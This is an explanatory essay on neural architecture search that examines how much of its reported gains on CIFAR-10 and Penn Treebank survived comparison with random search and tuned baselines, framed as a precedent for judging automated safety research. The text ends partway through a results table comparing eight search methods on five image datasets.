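# Whether gains from neural architecture search survived strong baselines, as a precedent for automated safety research

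## What is neural architecture search, and how were its gains first shown?

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the design of a neural network's structure. A neural network is a set of simple mathematical operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, that training fits to data. Its architecture is chosen before training and specifies how many layers there are, what each one computes and how they connect. People long made these choices by hand, from experience and by trial and error. In NAS, a program tries many architectures and keeps the one with the best score.

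Neural architecture search (NAS) dates back to the late 1980s, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022), but few people paid attention to it before 2016. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) then reported an image classifier that rivalled the best hand-designed ones and a language model that beat the best hand-designed language models. By the time of the survey, researchers had published more than 1,000 NAS papers in two years. The field has since moved on to much larger models, and *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) lists searches in which a language model proposes the candidates. But the results that later studies re-examined most closely date from 2016 to 2018.

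### The three parts of a search

A NAS method has three parts. The search space is the set of candidate architectures the search can propose, and people usually design it. The search strategy is the rule for choosing which candidate to try next. The evaluation scores each candidate.

A small example comes from Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, who introduced a method known as ENAS. They searched for a recurrent cell, a small module that reads a text one word at a time and combines each word with a running summary of what came before. Their example cell has four nodes. For each node the search makes two choices, an earlier node to take as input and an operation to apply to it. The operations are four standard functions, among them tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which turns negative numbers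 into zero. One possible cell looks like this:

1. Node 1 takes the current word and the running summary and applies tanh.
2. Node 2 takes the output of node 1 and applies ReLU.
3. Node 3 takes the output of node 2 and applies ReLU.
4. Node 4 goes back to the output of node 1 and applies tanh.

No other node uses the outputs of nodes 3 and 4, so their average becomes the output of the cell. Node 2 can take its input from one earlier node, node 3 from two and node 4 from three. Each node can use any of four functions, so there are 4⁴ × 3 × 2 × 1 = 1,536 possible cells. Pham and colleagues used twelve nodes rather than four, which gives about 10¹⁵.

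To score a cell in the most straightforward way, one trains a network built from it and then measures its performance on validation data, examples that played no part in fitting the weights. White and colleagues write the whole problem as

$$\min_{a \in A} L_{val}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, a)$$

Here *A* is the search space, *a* is one architecture and *w* is its weights. For each architecture, training finds the weights *w*\* with the lowest loss *L*, a measure of error, on the training data. The search then looks for the architecture whose trained network has the lowest loss on the validation data. A third set of examples, the test data, is not used in the search and is kept for measuring the result reported in the paper.

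The most influential search space for images came from *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), whose networks are called NASNet. Zoph and colleagues fixed the overall layout by hand, as a stack of repeated cells, and searched only for the design of two kinds of cell, one that preserves the size of the image and one that halves it. Each cell consists of five blocks. According to *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (Wistuba, Rawat and Pedapati, 2019), a block is fully described by its two inputs and the operation applied to each. The search chose from 13 operations that were already common in hand-designed networks.

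Researchers therefore built a good deal of human knowledge into the search space before any search began. White and colleagues describe a trade-off between a small space with many hand-picked decisions, where a strong architecture is easy to find, and a large space of primitive parts, which leaves more room for something new but takes longer to search.

### Search strategies, and what made them cheap

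Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A second neural network, the controller, writes out an architecture one choice at a time. The system trains that architecture, uses its validation accuracy as the reward, and adjusts the controller to make choices that led to high rewards more likely. For the image task, they trained 12,800 architectures, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The same kind of controller produced NASNet, but it chose only the contents of cells. That search took four days on 500 GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one GPU running for one day).

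Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used evolution, which needs no controller. Their program kept a population of 100 trained architectures. At each step it drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate one with a small random change, trained the copy and discarded the oldest member of the population. They describe evolution as "random search plus selection". A run trained 20,000 models on 450 GPUs over about a week, and the best architecture it found was AmoebaNet-A.

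A third approach, *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018), makes the choice of operation gradual. It puts all the candidate operations on each connection at once and blends their outputs in adjustable proportions, whereas other methods put one operation on each connection. Because the proportions change smoothly, the program can improve them by gradient descent, the same step-by-step method that trains the weights. It alternates between adjusting the weights on training data and the proportions on validation data. At the end it keeps only the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch.

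The early searches needed a lot of compute because they trained each candidate from scratch to convergence. Pham and colleagues observed that these searches then recorded the candidate's accuracy and threw its trained weights away. ENAS instead uses weight sharing, in which many architectures use one common set of trained weights. In the four-node cell above, each possible connection has its own table of weights. All cells that contain the connection from node 1 to node 4 use the same table for it, so a training step on one of them changes the table for all of them. A new candidate then needs only a quick check on some validation data. The ENAS search took less than 16 hours on a single GPU, which Pham and colleagues estimated was more than a thousand times less compute than the earlier approach. DARTS also shares weights, and its image search took four GPU-days.

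The tradeoff of sharing weights is less reliable scores. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that the procedure isn't guaranteed to converge, and that no single architecture can reach its best performance with weights that must serve all the others. The search may therefore rank candidates differently than it would if each were trained separately. Both ENAS and DARTS retrain the winner from scratch before testing it, which makes its final score sound but doesn't show whether the search missed a better architecture.

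### The two standard tests

Most of these claims rested on two datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with 10,000 of the images reserved for testing. The usual score is test error, the percentage of test images that a network misclassifies, so lower is better. Penn Treebank is a collection of English text in which a model has to predict each next word. The score is perplexity, and lower is again better. A perplexity of 60 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

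The table gives the figures each team published for its own method. The compute figure for the 2016 search comes from a later count by Zoph and colleagues.

| Method | Search strategy | Cost of the image search (GPU-days) | CIFAR-10 test error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First NAS networks (2016) | Reinforcement learning | 22,400 | 3.65% | 62.4 |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning, cells only | 2,000 | 2.65%* | – |
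| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution, cells only | 3,150 | 3.34% | – |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning with weight sharing | about 0.5 | 2.89%* | 55.8 |
| DARTS | Gradient descent with weight sharing | 4 | 2.76%* | 55.7 |

\* Trained with cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image.

A larger NASNet-A reached 2.40% error on CIFAR-10, beating the previous record of 2.56%, set by a hand-designed network of similar size that also used cutout. Zoph and colleagues then used the cell on ImageNet, a far larger image collection, and beat the best published hand-designed network by 1.2 percentage points.

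Such scores also depended on the training protocol, which is everything about how a network is trained other than its architecture. Cutout, one part of that protocol, alone lowered the smaller NASNet-A's error from 3.41% to 2.65%, a bigger change than any difference among the three starred results. Researchers also made changes after the search. The best network from the 2016 image search had an error of 4.47% after Zoph and Le tuned its training settings by grid search (trying out combinations of values), and 3.65% when they widened every layer. On Penn Treebank, Liu and colleagues trained the published ENAS cell in their own set-up and got a perplexity of 58.6, whereas Pham and colleagues had reported 55.8.

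### Two questions, and the first attempts to answer them

When a network found by search scores well, two questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether the network beats what people could already build. The second is whether the search method explains the good score, or whether almost any way of picking from the same search space would have done about as well.

They call for different comparisons. The artefact should be compared with a tuned baseline, an ordinary method whose settings have been optimised with about as much effort as went into the new method. The tuning matters a great deal. The 2016 cell, at 62.4, beat every earlier model that Zoph and Le listed for Penn Treebank. But in the comparison that Pham and colleagues published two years later, an LSTM, the standard recurrent cell since the 1990s, did better. After a thorough search over its settings, it reached 59.5 with less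 than half as many weights.

Two baselines are useful for judging a search strategy. Random sampling draws one candidate at random and uses it, which on average gives the typical quality of the search space. Random search draws many candidates at random, scores them and keeps the best. It therefore includes the gain from selecting among many candidates, so comparing a strategy with it shows what the strategy's way of choosing candidates adds. White and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the best of *k* random draws can be expected to fall in about the top 100/*k* per cent of the space.

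The two answers can differ. If people have filled a search space with good networks, a random draw from it may beat the older designs even though the search did little. A strategy can also clearly beat random search inside a poor space and still lose to a well-tuned ordinary network.

The teams with the largest budgets compared their strategies with random search fairly seriously. Zoph and Le reported that reinforcement learning found better cells than random search on Penn Treebank, judged by both the single best model and the average of the top ones. Zoph and colleagues gave both methods the same computing resources on CIFAR-10, and the best model from reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point ahead in validation accuracy after 20 passes through the training data. They still called random search "a difficult baseline to beat" and took its good performance as a sign that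 the search space was well built. Real and colleagues ran the most careful of these early tests, running evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each with the same code and 20,000 models per run. Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search. Real and colleagues also explained that such evidence was rare because most studies used their own search space and training techniques, so nobody could tell what the algorithm itself had contributed.

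As searches came to need less compute, the comparisons became less thorough. Pham and colleagues tested whether ENAS finds good architectures or whether the design of the search space accounts for the results. They drew one random architecture from each search space and trained it the same way as the one ENAS found. The random recurrent cell had a perplexity of 81.2, against 55.8 for the ENAS cell. The random image cells had an error of 6.77% against 3.54%, and a random whole network 5.86% against 4.23%. These gaps are large, but one random architecture is weak evidence about a space of 10¹⁵ cells. The comparison also favored ENAS, because its architecture was the top scorer among several that the trained controller had proposed, while the random one had gone through no selection. That selection would have produced some of the gap even if the controller had learned nothing.

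Liu and colleagues went further and used real random search, though on a small scale. For CIFAR-10 they took the best of 24 random architectures, which had an error of 3.29% against 2.76% for DARTS. For Penn Treebank they took the best of 8, with a perplexity of 59.4 against 55.7. By the rule above, 24 draws should reach about the top 4 per cent of the space and 8 draws only the top 12 or 13 per cent. Random search got as many GPU-days as DARTS on images and twice as many on text, so the comparison was fair in computing time. But random search used them to train each candidate separately, while DARTS shared weights among candidates. The gap therefore reflects both the search strategy and faster evaluation, and these results don't show how much each contributed. Liu and colleagues found random search "competitive" on both tasks and credited the design of the search space.

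Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, objected to baselines that used only a few evaluations. They also objected that nobody had run the leading general-purpose tuning methods on the standard NAS tests, even though choosing an architecture is a kind of tuning. When they and others gave random search better conditions, much of the gap between it and NAS closed.

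Research agents are language models that propose, code, run and revise experiments with little human help. They search in a similar way, trying a change, scoring it and building on whatever scored best. The search space is any change the model can propose and the set-up permits, and the search strategy is the model's own judgement about what to try next. Some of these agents, known as automated alignment researchers, try to improve a measure of a safety property of another model. When one of them reports a gain, a reader can ask how an ordinary method would have scored with the same amount of tuning, and what the best of many uninformed guesses would have scored on the same budget.

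## What was left when random search got the same budget?

Li and Talwalkar took their baselines from hyperparameter optimisation, which means choosing the settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of each training step. Random search does well at this. Shukla and colleagues give the usual explanation, which is that performance tends to depend on only a few settings, and random draws cover the values of those few better than a regular grid does.

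Real and colleagues ran random search at full scale, unlike the teams that allowed it only a few draws. But Li and Talwalkar objected that Real and colleagues trained every candidate in full, when stopping the bad ones early would have used far less compute. They therefore tried random search with early stopping and with weight sharing, two ways to score candidates using less compute. They used the same search spaces and final training as DARTS, and aimed for about the same compute.

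### Random search with early stopping

The first baseline is ASHA, short for asynchronous successive halving. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, explain the underlying idea with nine random candidates:

1. Train all nine for one unit of time.
2. Train the best three for three units each.
3. Train the best one for nine units.

Each round costs nine units, or 27 in all. Training all nine candidates for nine units each would cost 81.

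Plain successive halving has to finish a round before it can promote anything, so machines stand idle while the slowest candidate trains. Whenever a machine is free, ASHA promotes a candidate that ranks in the top fraction of those scored so far at its level, or starts a new random candidate if there is none. Some promotions are mistakes, because better candidates arrive later. Li and colleagues estimate about √*n* mistakes among the first *n* candidates, which would be about 17 in 300. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that ASHA often does significantly better in practice than plain successive halving.

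In the NAS experiments, Li and Talwalkar first trained each architecture for one epoch, or one pass through the training data. The top quarter then got four times as much training, and this selection repeated up to a maximum of 300 epochs. On images, this reduced the average GPU time per candidate to 19 minutes, from four hours in the random baseline of Liu and colleagues. With ASHA, they could therefore test more than 700 image architectures and more than 300 recurrent cells for text.

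ASHA draws each new architecture independently at random and uses the scores only to decide how long to train it. An earlier experiment by Li and colleagues on the same search spaces suggests that using past results to choose candidates would have added little. They compared successive halving, which also draws candidates at random, with BOHB, which stops candidates early in the same way but proposes new ones using a statistical model of past results. Over four trials, BOHB reached 3.36% error on CIFAR-10 and successive halving 3.42%. On Penn Treebank, their perplexities were 64.2 and 64.3. ASHA, with random proposals and no waiting, beat both methods, with 3.24% error on CIFAR-10 and a perplexity of 63.5 on Penn Treebank.

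### Random search with weight sharing

The second baseline borrows the cheap evaluation of ENAS and DARTS and leaves out their search strategies. It works as follows:

1. For each small batch of training examples, draw an architecture at random and update only the shared weights that it uses.
2. When the shared weights are ready, draw thousands more architectures at random, score each one with those weights on held-out data, and keep the best.
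3. Do all of this four times with different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices), train the four winners from scratch, and keep the best of them.
4. Train that network for longer on text, or ten times with new seeds on images, and report its test score.

Steps 3 and 4 follow the DARTS procedure. Random search uses no controller and doesn't gradually blend operations. For text, the cell has eight nodes, which allows about 2.6 billion cells. Li and Talwalkar scored 2,000 of them in each trial, at roughly 0.2 minutes per cell, including each cell's share of the time spent training the shared weights.

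Random search also uses less memory than DARTS. DARTS has to hold every candidate operation in memory at once, so it searches with a small network and builds the full-sized one afterwards. Random search holds only one architecture at a time, so on Penn Treebank Li and Talwalkar could search with the full-sized network from the start.

### How much of the lead disappeared

The table compares five results in the same two search spaces. GPU-days include the retraining needed to choose among finalists.

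| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 test error | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published random search, best of 8 or 24 | 59.4 | 2 | 3.29% | 4 |
| ASHA | 56.4 | 2 | 3.03% | 9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 (second run 56.5) | 1.25 | 2.85% (average of six runs 2.92%) | just under 10 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2 | 2.76% | 5 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2 | 2.78% | 10 |

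DARTS beat the published random baselines by 3.7 points of perplexity on text (59.4 − 55.7) and 0.53 percentage points of error on images (3.29 − 2.76). It beat ASHA by 0.7 points of perplexity (56.4 − 55.7) and 0.27 percentage points of error (3.03 − 2.76). So its lead shrank by about four fifths on text and half on images. The remaining lead on images amounts to 27 of the 10,000 test images.

The budgets matched on text but less well on images, where ASHA used more than twice the compute of the old random baseline and almost twice what Liu and colleagues had used for DARTS. Li and Talwalkar matched ASHA to their own rerun of DARTS, which used more compute because they trained each of the four finalists for 600 epochs before choosing, compared with 100 for Liu and colleagues. They trained longer because the finalist that ranked first after 100 epochs came last after 600, and the eventual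 winner had been third. But the extra compute did not improve the DARTS result, so the image comparison somewhat favored random search.

The two baselines make it possible to split the original lead by cause. Moving from a few fully trained candidates to ASHA lowered perplexity on text by 3.0 points and error on images by 0.26. Moving from ASHA to random search with weight sharing, averaged over its runs, lowered them by another 0.4 and 0.11, and moving from there to the published DARTS result lowered them by 0.3 and 0.16. Only the last step replaces random choice with the DARTS search strategy, and it accounts for about 8 per cent of the original lead on text and 30 per cent on images. The split is rough, because budgets and network sizes also changed between steps, but most of the apparent benefit of the search strategy came from scoring more candidates using less compute for each.

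On text, the remaining gain may be noise. DARTS beat ASHA by 0.7, but random search with weight sharing varied by a full point between two sets of seeds, reaching 55.5 with one and 56.5 with the other. The same caution applies to Li and Talwalkar's claim that 55.5 was the best NAS result on Penn Treebank, since the second run would not have supported it.

On images, the remaining lead is small but looks more reliable. The six runs of random search with weight sharing had error rates between 2.85% and 3.00%, and both DARTS results were lower than all six. If the two methods were equally good, DARTS would take the top two of the eight places by luck about once in 28 times. DARTS probably found better image networks than random search did, with error rates lower by a tenth or two of a percentage point.

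### The hand-designed networks in the same comparison

These results concern the search strategy. Li and Talwalkar also listed hand-designed networks, which bear on the separate question of whether the searched networks beat what people could already build.

An ordinary LSTM trained with DropConnect, a technique that randomly removes connections during training, had a perplexity of 57.3. Tuning the settings of such a network with ASHA took 13 GPU-days and lowered the perplexity to 56.3. ASHA did about as well when it searched for a new cell, reaching 56.4 with much less compute. Liu and colleagues had compared DARTS with a tuned LSTM at 58.3 and took the 2.6-point lead as a sign that architecture search adds something that tuning cannot. DARTS led the LSTM that ASHA tuned by 0.6 points.

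One hand-designed model beat every searched cell, so getting the best result on this language-modeling test in early 2019 didn't require NAS. The model, an LSTM with a "mixture of softmaxes" that blends several predictions of the next word, reached 54.4. This doesn't prove that the LSTM is the better cell, because a searched cell could use the same output layer, and Li and Talwalkar expected it to improve theirs.

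On CIFAR-10, the best hand-designed networks in the comparison also beat DARTS, with error rates of 2.56% and 2.31%. They had about 26 million weights, while the DARTS network had 3.3 million. The searched networks were therefore much smaller for their accuracy, which is useful in practice, but they were not more accurate.

### How even was the comparison?

The budgets in the table exclude tuning the weight-sharing baseline. Li and Talwalkar tried four settings on text and five on images, with four trials of each, and used the best one in the final evaluation. With the settings that DARTS used, the image networks from random search averaged 3.45% error, compared with 2.94% for the finalists of the DARTS rerun. Training the shared weights for longer, scoring more candidates and searching with a larger network lowered the random-search error to 3.03%. This improvement of 0.42 points is more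 than twice the final gap between the two methods.

Tuning the baseline was not unfair, since the DARTS settings presumably took some tuning too, though Li and Talwalkar noted that they did not know how much. But because the baseline was tuned, its result does not show that any careless random search would have done as well as DARTS. ASHA is better evidence because it ran with its default settings. The fall in the DARTS lead from 3.7 to 0.7 and from 0.53 to 0.27 comes from ASHA alone.

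Network size is a second difference. All the recurrent networks had about 23 million weights, so size doesn't bias the text results. The image networks shared a fixed overall layout but differed in size, because some operations have more weights than others. ASHA's winner had 2.2 million weights, the DARTS network 3.3 million and the winner from random search with weight sharing 4.3 million. Larger networks of the same kind tend to be more accurate, so some of DARTS's 0.27-point lead over ASHA may be due to size. Random search with weight sharing came out slightly behind DARTS despite its larger network. Li and Talwalkar had also let their image search choose a "zero" operation, meaning no connection, which DARTS excluded from its final networks. They suspected that excluding it would have helped random search.

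The most serious objection is that Li and Talwalkar may have used test data to choose architectures. They write that in the image experiments they used the shared weights to score random architectures "on the test set", and the sentence also appears in the conference proceedings version. If that is accurate, they chose among thousands of candidates using the same images that later supplied the reported score. But elsewhere they describe the scoring data as held out, and their appendix details a procedure that scores every candidate on ten small batches of validation data, then the best ten of each thousand on the full validation set. That level of detail makes a wording error more likely than actual use of the test set.

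The next step has a less ambiguous problem. Li and Talwalkar compared the retrained image networks by test error and used the results to choose both the setting and the finalist, so in effect they picked the best of 20 networks on the test set. They chose among the finalists of their DARTS rerun in the same way, whereas Liu and colleagues say that they never used the test set for selection. Picking a network by its test error makes it look better than it would on fresh images. Part of that bias comes from luck in a single training run. That part was small here, since the chosen network had 2.83% error when they picked it and averaged 2.85% when they trained it again with ten seeds. Retraining would not remove any accidental fit to those particular 10,000 test images.

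This flaw favours random search, so it cannot explain why DARTS stayed ahead on images. But the true gap on images may be a little wider than the reported one, which weakens the claim that random search with weight sharing was "comparable" to DARTS there. Most of the DARTS lead disappeared in the text results, which don't have this flaw because Li and Talwalkar made those choices on validation perplexity.

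"Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search" makes a weaker case about ENAS than about DARTS. Its abstract states that ASHA did at least as well as ENAS on both tests. For images, this relies on ASHA's best seed out of ten, which had an error of 2.85% against the published 2.89% for ENAS. ASHA's average error was worse, at 3.03%. For text, the paper lists ENAS at a perplexity of 56.3, slightly worse than the 55.8 reported by Pham and colleagues, and ASHA roughly ties with the listed figure at 56.4.

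Li and Talwalkar also had an interest in the outcome. Both had helped to develop ASHA, and Talwalkar was affiliated with Determined AI, a company that built ASHA into its commercial tuning service. The company publicised the study in a post titled *Random Search is a hard baseline to beat for Neural Architecture Search*. But Li and Talwalkar released their code and seeds, reported the disappointing second run on text, and thanked an outside group led by Frank Hutter, whose attempt to reproduce their work had prompted additional experiments.

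### Could anyone repeat the original results?

Li and Talwalkar also audited 12 papers that had introduced NAS methods at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2018. For each paper, they checked for the search code, the code for training and testing the final network, the random seeds, and a record of any tuning done after the search. They found that none of the papers could be reproduced exactly.

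Li and Talwalkar reached that result by checking whether the materials needed to reproduce the 12 papers were available, not by rerunning the searches. Six papers came with code for both the search and the final network, one came with only the code for the final network, and five came with neither. None of the seven with code supplied its random seeds, which was enough by itself to fail the check. A paper could fail and still be right, so the audit gives no estimate of how many of the 12 results were wrong.

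Li and Talwalkar had mixed success with the published results they tried to reproduce. Their new DARTS search came within 0.2 points of the published perplexity and 0.02 points of the published error, which is close for such a random method. They also trained the published ENAS recurrent cell with the published code, but could not reach the published perplexity. The ENAS team later released new code with new results, which Li and Talwalkar did not check.

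Li and Talwalkar also found that ten of the 12 papers reported only the best architecture found, presumably from a single search. The DARTS paper was one of the two exceptions. For judging search strategies, this matters more than the missing seeds, because a single search shows little about a method when new seeds can move the result by a full point, as on Penn Treebank. Li and Talwalkar noted that ten independent runs were standard in hyperparameter optimisation, but they did only two on text and six on images themselves. They said their experiments took several months and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

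*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* only partly meets the reproducibility standard it applies to other papers. Its ASHA results depend on the order in which machines finish, so nobody can reproduce them exactly. Its weight-sharing runs are repeatable only on specific hardware. According to liamcli's notes in *randomNAS_release*, the study's code repository, the image results need one model of GPU and the text results another.

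Repeated runs soon became practical because tests needed less computing. *NAS-Bench-1Shot1* (Zela, Siems and Hutter, 2020) used a large table of already trained architectures, so researchers could look up a network's accuracy instead of training it, and compared several weight-sharing methods with general-purpose optimisers. Reporting habits also changed. *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025) includes a completed checklist of good practice, with items on comparing the method with random search, running it several times and reporting the seeds. *LESS* (2026) reports 24 independently seeded searches, eight of them a planned replication of the first 16, and counts each whole search as one observation.

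Random search is still hard to beat under these better conditions. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes a comparison of evolution and random search that followed Li and Talwalkar's protocol and gave both methods the same search space, starting architecture and training. Each method won on three tasks. The paper's explanation is that the search space contains many strong candidates, so even random draws find them.

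## Where did the accuracy come from, if not from the search?

Li and Talwalkar found that random search nearly matched DARTS when both used the same search space and final training. Two other groups used a simpler control, random sampling, to measure how much accuracy comes from the search space and training. The search's contribution is the accuracy it gains over the average randomly sampled architecture.

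### Ten searches against ten random draws

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, tested ENAS, DARTS and NAO. NAO trains a second network to predict how well architectures will perform, and searches for those with high predictions. The researchers ran each search ten times with different seeds and trained each resulting architecture from scratch. For comparison, they trained ten random architectures, one per seed, in the same way.

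This is easier to beat than random search, so a method that beats it may still do no better than the best of many random draws.

The table gives averages and standard deviations over the runs. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the method and random sampling performed equally well on average.

| Measure | Random sampling | ENAS | DARTS | NAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
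| Penn Treebank validation perplexity | 60.13 ± 0.65 | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 61.99 ± 1.95 |
| p-value, Penn Treebank | – | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 96.44% ± 0.19 | 96.79% ± 0.11 | 96.62% ± 0.23 | 96.86% ± 0.17 |
| p-value, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

On text, the searches gave little or no improvement over random sampling. Only ENAS had a better average than the random cells, by a quarter of a point of perplexity. Pham and colleagues had reported that it beat a single random cell by 25 points. NAO did worse than random sampling, by more than chance would explain. The best cell in the experiment was a random one, with a perplexity of 57.6. After training for 4,000 epochs instead of 1,000, it reached 55.9, close to the 55.7 that Liu and colleagues had published for DARTS.

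DARTS also depended heavily on its seed. Yu and colleagues reproduced the published 55.7 with the seed that Liu and colleagues released, but the average over the next ten seeds was 60.6. Shorter training probably accounts for some of the difference.

The image results are harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that none of the methods "significantly outperforms random sampling". Its own tests give p = 0.01 for ENAS and 0.00 for NAO. With ten runs on each side, the reported averages and spreads put the gap between each of these methods and random sampling at about five standard errors (a standard error is the typical chance error in a difference between averages). Luck is not a plausible explanation for gaps that large, so as a statistical claim the conclusion is wrong for two of the three methods on images.

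The claim is easier to defend if it is about the size of the gains. ENAS gained 0.35 percentage points and NAO 0.42, or 35 and 42 more correct images out of 10,000. These gains remove about a tenth of the errors that an average random network makes, which is useful but modest. They are detectable only because the networks in this space differ so little in accuracy. A second table in the paper, with slightly different averages, puts the best of the ten random networks at 96.74% and the average ENAS network at 96.76%. Choosing the best network by its test score overstates its accuracy, and finding it meant training ten networks in full, which takes far more compute than an ENAS search. Still, ten random draws included a network about as good as the search typically found. In the same table, a fourth method, BayesNAS, scored half a percentage point below random sampling.

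Yu and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of their paper that a random policy outperforms the leading algorithms on average, according to reading notes by vitalab (2019). The final abstract says that the algorithms and the random policy "perform similarly", which fits the text results well but slightly understates ENAS and NAO's performance on images.

### Weight sharing scrambled the rankings

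The gains may be this small because the search space contains only good architectures, leaving little to find, or because it contains much better ones that the searches miss. Yu and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by using spaces small enough that they could know the true quality of every candidate.

The text experiment used a recurrent cell with two nodes instead of twelve, which left 2! × 4² = 32 possible cells. Training each one ten times took about 5,000 GPU-hours. No search method found the best cell in any run. ENAS returned the same cell in all ten runs. DARTS never found any of the top five, and the cells it chose had an average perplexity of 71.3, worse than the average of 69.7 across all 32 cells.

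For images, they used NAS-Bench-101, a public table of the accuracies of 423,624 small networks. The best network in the table has an accuracy of 95.06%. Part of that figure is luck, since it is the highest of so many noisy scores, but the searches fell well short of it. The best network from ten NAO runs had 93.33% and ranked 19,552nd. The chance that ten random draws would all rank below it is

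$$\left(1 - \frac{19{,}552}{423{,}624}\right)^{10} \approx 0.62$$

The same calculation gives 0.24 for DARTS and 0.07 for ENAS, so the best of ten random draws would usually be better than the best network found in ten DARTS or ENAS searches. Even the network NAO selected always came from the random pool its search started with.

So in these spaces there was something to find. Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to weight sharing, which all three methods use to score candidates. A search doesn't need accurate scores, but it does need the better candidates to score higher. Kendall's tau (τ) measures how far two rankings of the same *n* items agree. Take every possible pair of items, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (*C*) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (*D*), and compute

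$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so when τ is 0.5, the two rankings put three pairs in four in the same order.

Yu and colleagues trained the shared weights on randomly drawn architectures, as Li and Talwalkar had done. They then compared how the architectures ranked with the shared weights and how they ranked when trained separately. Over ten runs, the average rank correlation τ was −0.004 for recurrent cells, no better than a random ranking, and the best run reached only 0.282. For image cells with seven nodes the average was 0.195, so the shared weights put just under 60 per cent of pairs in the right order. Smaller image cells did better, with 0.441 for four nodes, 0.314 for five and 0.214 for six.

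They then removed weight sharing and let ENAS and NAO learn from the accuracies in the table. Average accuracy rose from 91.83% to 93.54% for ENAS and from 92.59% to 93.08% for NAO. The probability of beating ten random draws rose from 0.07 to 0.90 for ENAS and from 0.62 to 0.92 for NAO. The search strategies could therefore learn something when the scores they learned from were reliable. But this comparison counts one random draw per run and ignores the many table entries that a strategy looks up while it learns. Random search with the same number of look-ups would be a stronger baseline.

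#### Why sharing has this effect

In *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked for the mechanism in a space of just 64 image architectures. They trained each one separately ten times to establish the true ranking, then trained all 64 with shared weights. Near the end of shared training, they scored every architecture after each mini-batch.

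The architecture that had just been trained on a batch usually ranked first, even if it was one of the worse ones. Each training step pulls the shared weights towards values that suit one candidate and away from values that suit others. The ranking therefore depends on when training stops. In one run, its agreement with the true ranking varied between 0.0 and 0.6 during the last 128 batches.

On average, the shared ranking agreed with the true one at a τ of 0.46 to 0.51, compared with 0.80 for a ranking from a fresh round of separate training. The architecture that ranked first under sharing had a true rank of about 16 to 19 out of 64. The shared scores were still good enough to weed out bad candidates, and their main weakness was in telling good ones apart. Zhang and colleagues raised τ to between about 0.6 and 0.8 by giving each architecture its own copy of the shared weights and training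 it on only a few more batches.

The harm from weight sharing also depends on the search space and the set-up. *How Does Supernet Help in Neural Architecture Search?* (2020) reports that weight sharing clearly beat random search in spaces where the correlation between the shared-weight rankings and the true rankings was above 0.4. In some other cases, the shared-weight scores correlated more with a network's size than with its true accuracy, so the search mostly learned to pick big networks.

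*An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann, 2021), a follow-up that took more than 700 GPU-days, tested 14 common choices in the training of shared weights. It measured τ counting accuracies within 0.1 points of each other as ties. On NAS-Bench-101, one change to how networks of different widths share weights raised τ from 0.22 to 0.46. In the DARTS space, τ stayed at about 0.2. Ordinary settings such as the learning rate mattered most, and several popular techniques made results worse.

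More careful tuning of the evaluation, with no change in search strategy, raised the average accuracy of random search with weight sharing on NAS-Bench-101 from 89.89% to 93.12%, above the published results for ENAS, DARTS and NAO. In the DARTS space, the same method reached 97.08% after full training, compared with 97.11% for ENAS, 97.10% for NAO and 97.37% for DARTS.

*Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) distinguishes the gain that a search predicts from the accuracy after independent training, and notes that linking the two requires assumptions about prediction error.

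### Eight methods on five datasets

The experiments on small spaces don't show what happens in the full-sized ones that people used. *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and smaller collections of sports events (Sport8), indoor scenes (MIT67) and flowers (Flowers102).

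Each method came with its own search space and training code, so comparing raw accuracies would have mixed these with the quality of the search. Yang and colleagues therefore ran each method eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same space, and trained all 16 with that method's protocol. They then calculated the relative improvement

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

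where *Acc*ₘ is the average accuracy of the networks that the method found and *Acc*ᵣ is the average accuracy of the random ones. Zero means that the search added nothing. The results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Dataset | DARTS | PDARTS | NSGANET | ENAS | CNAS | MANAS | StacNAS | NAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
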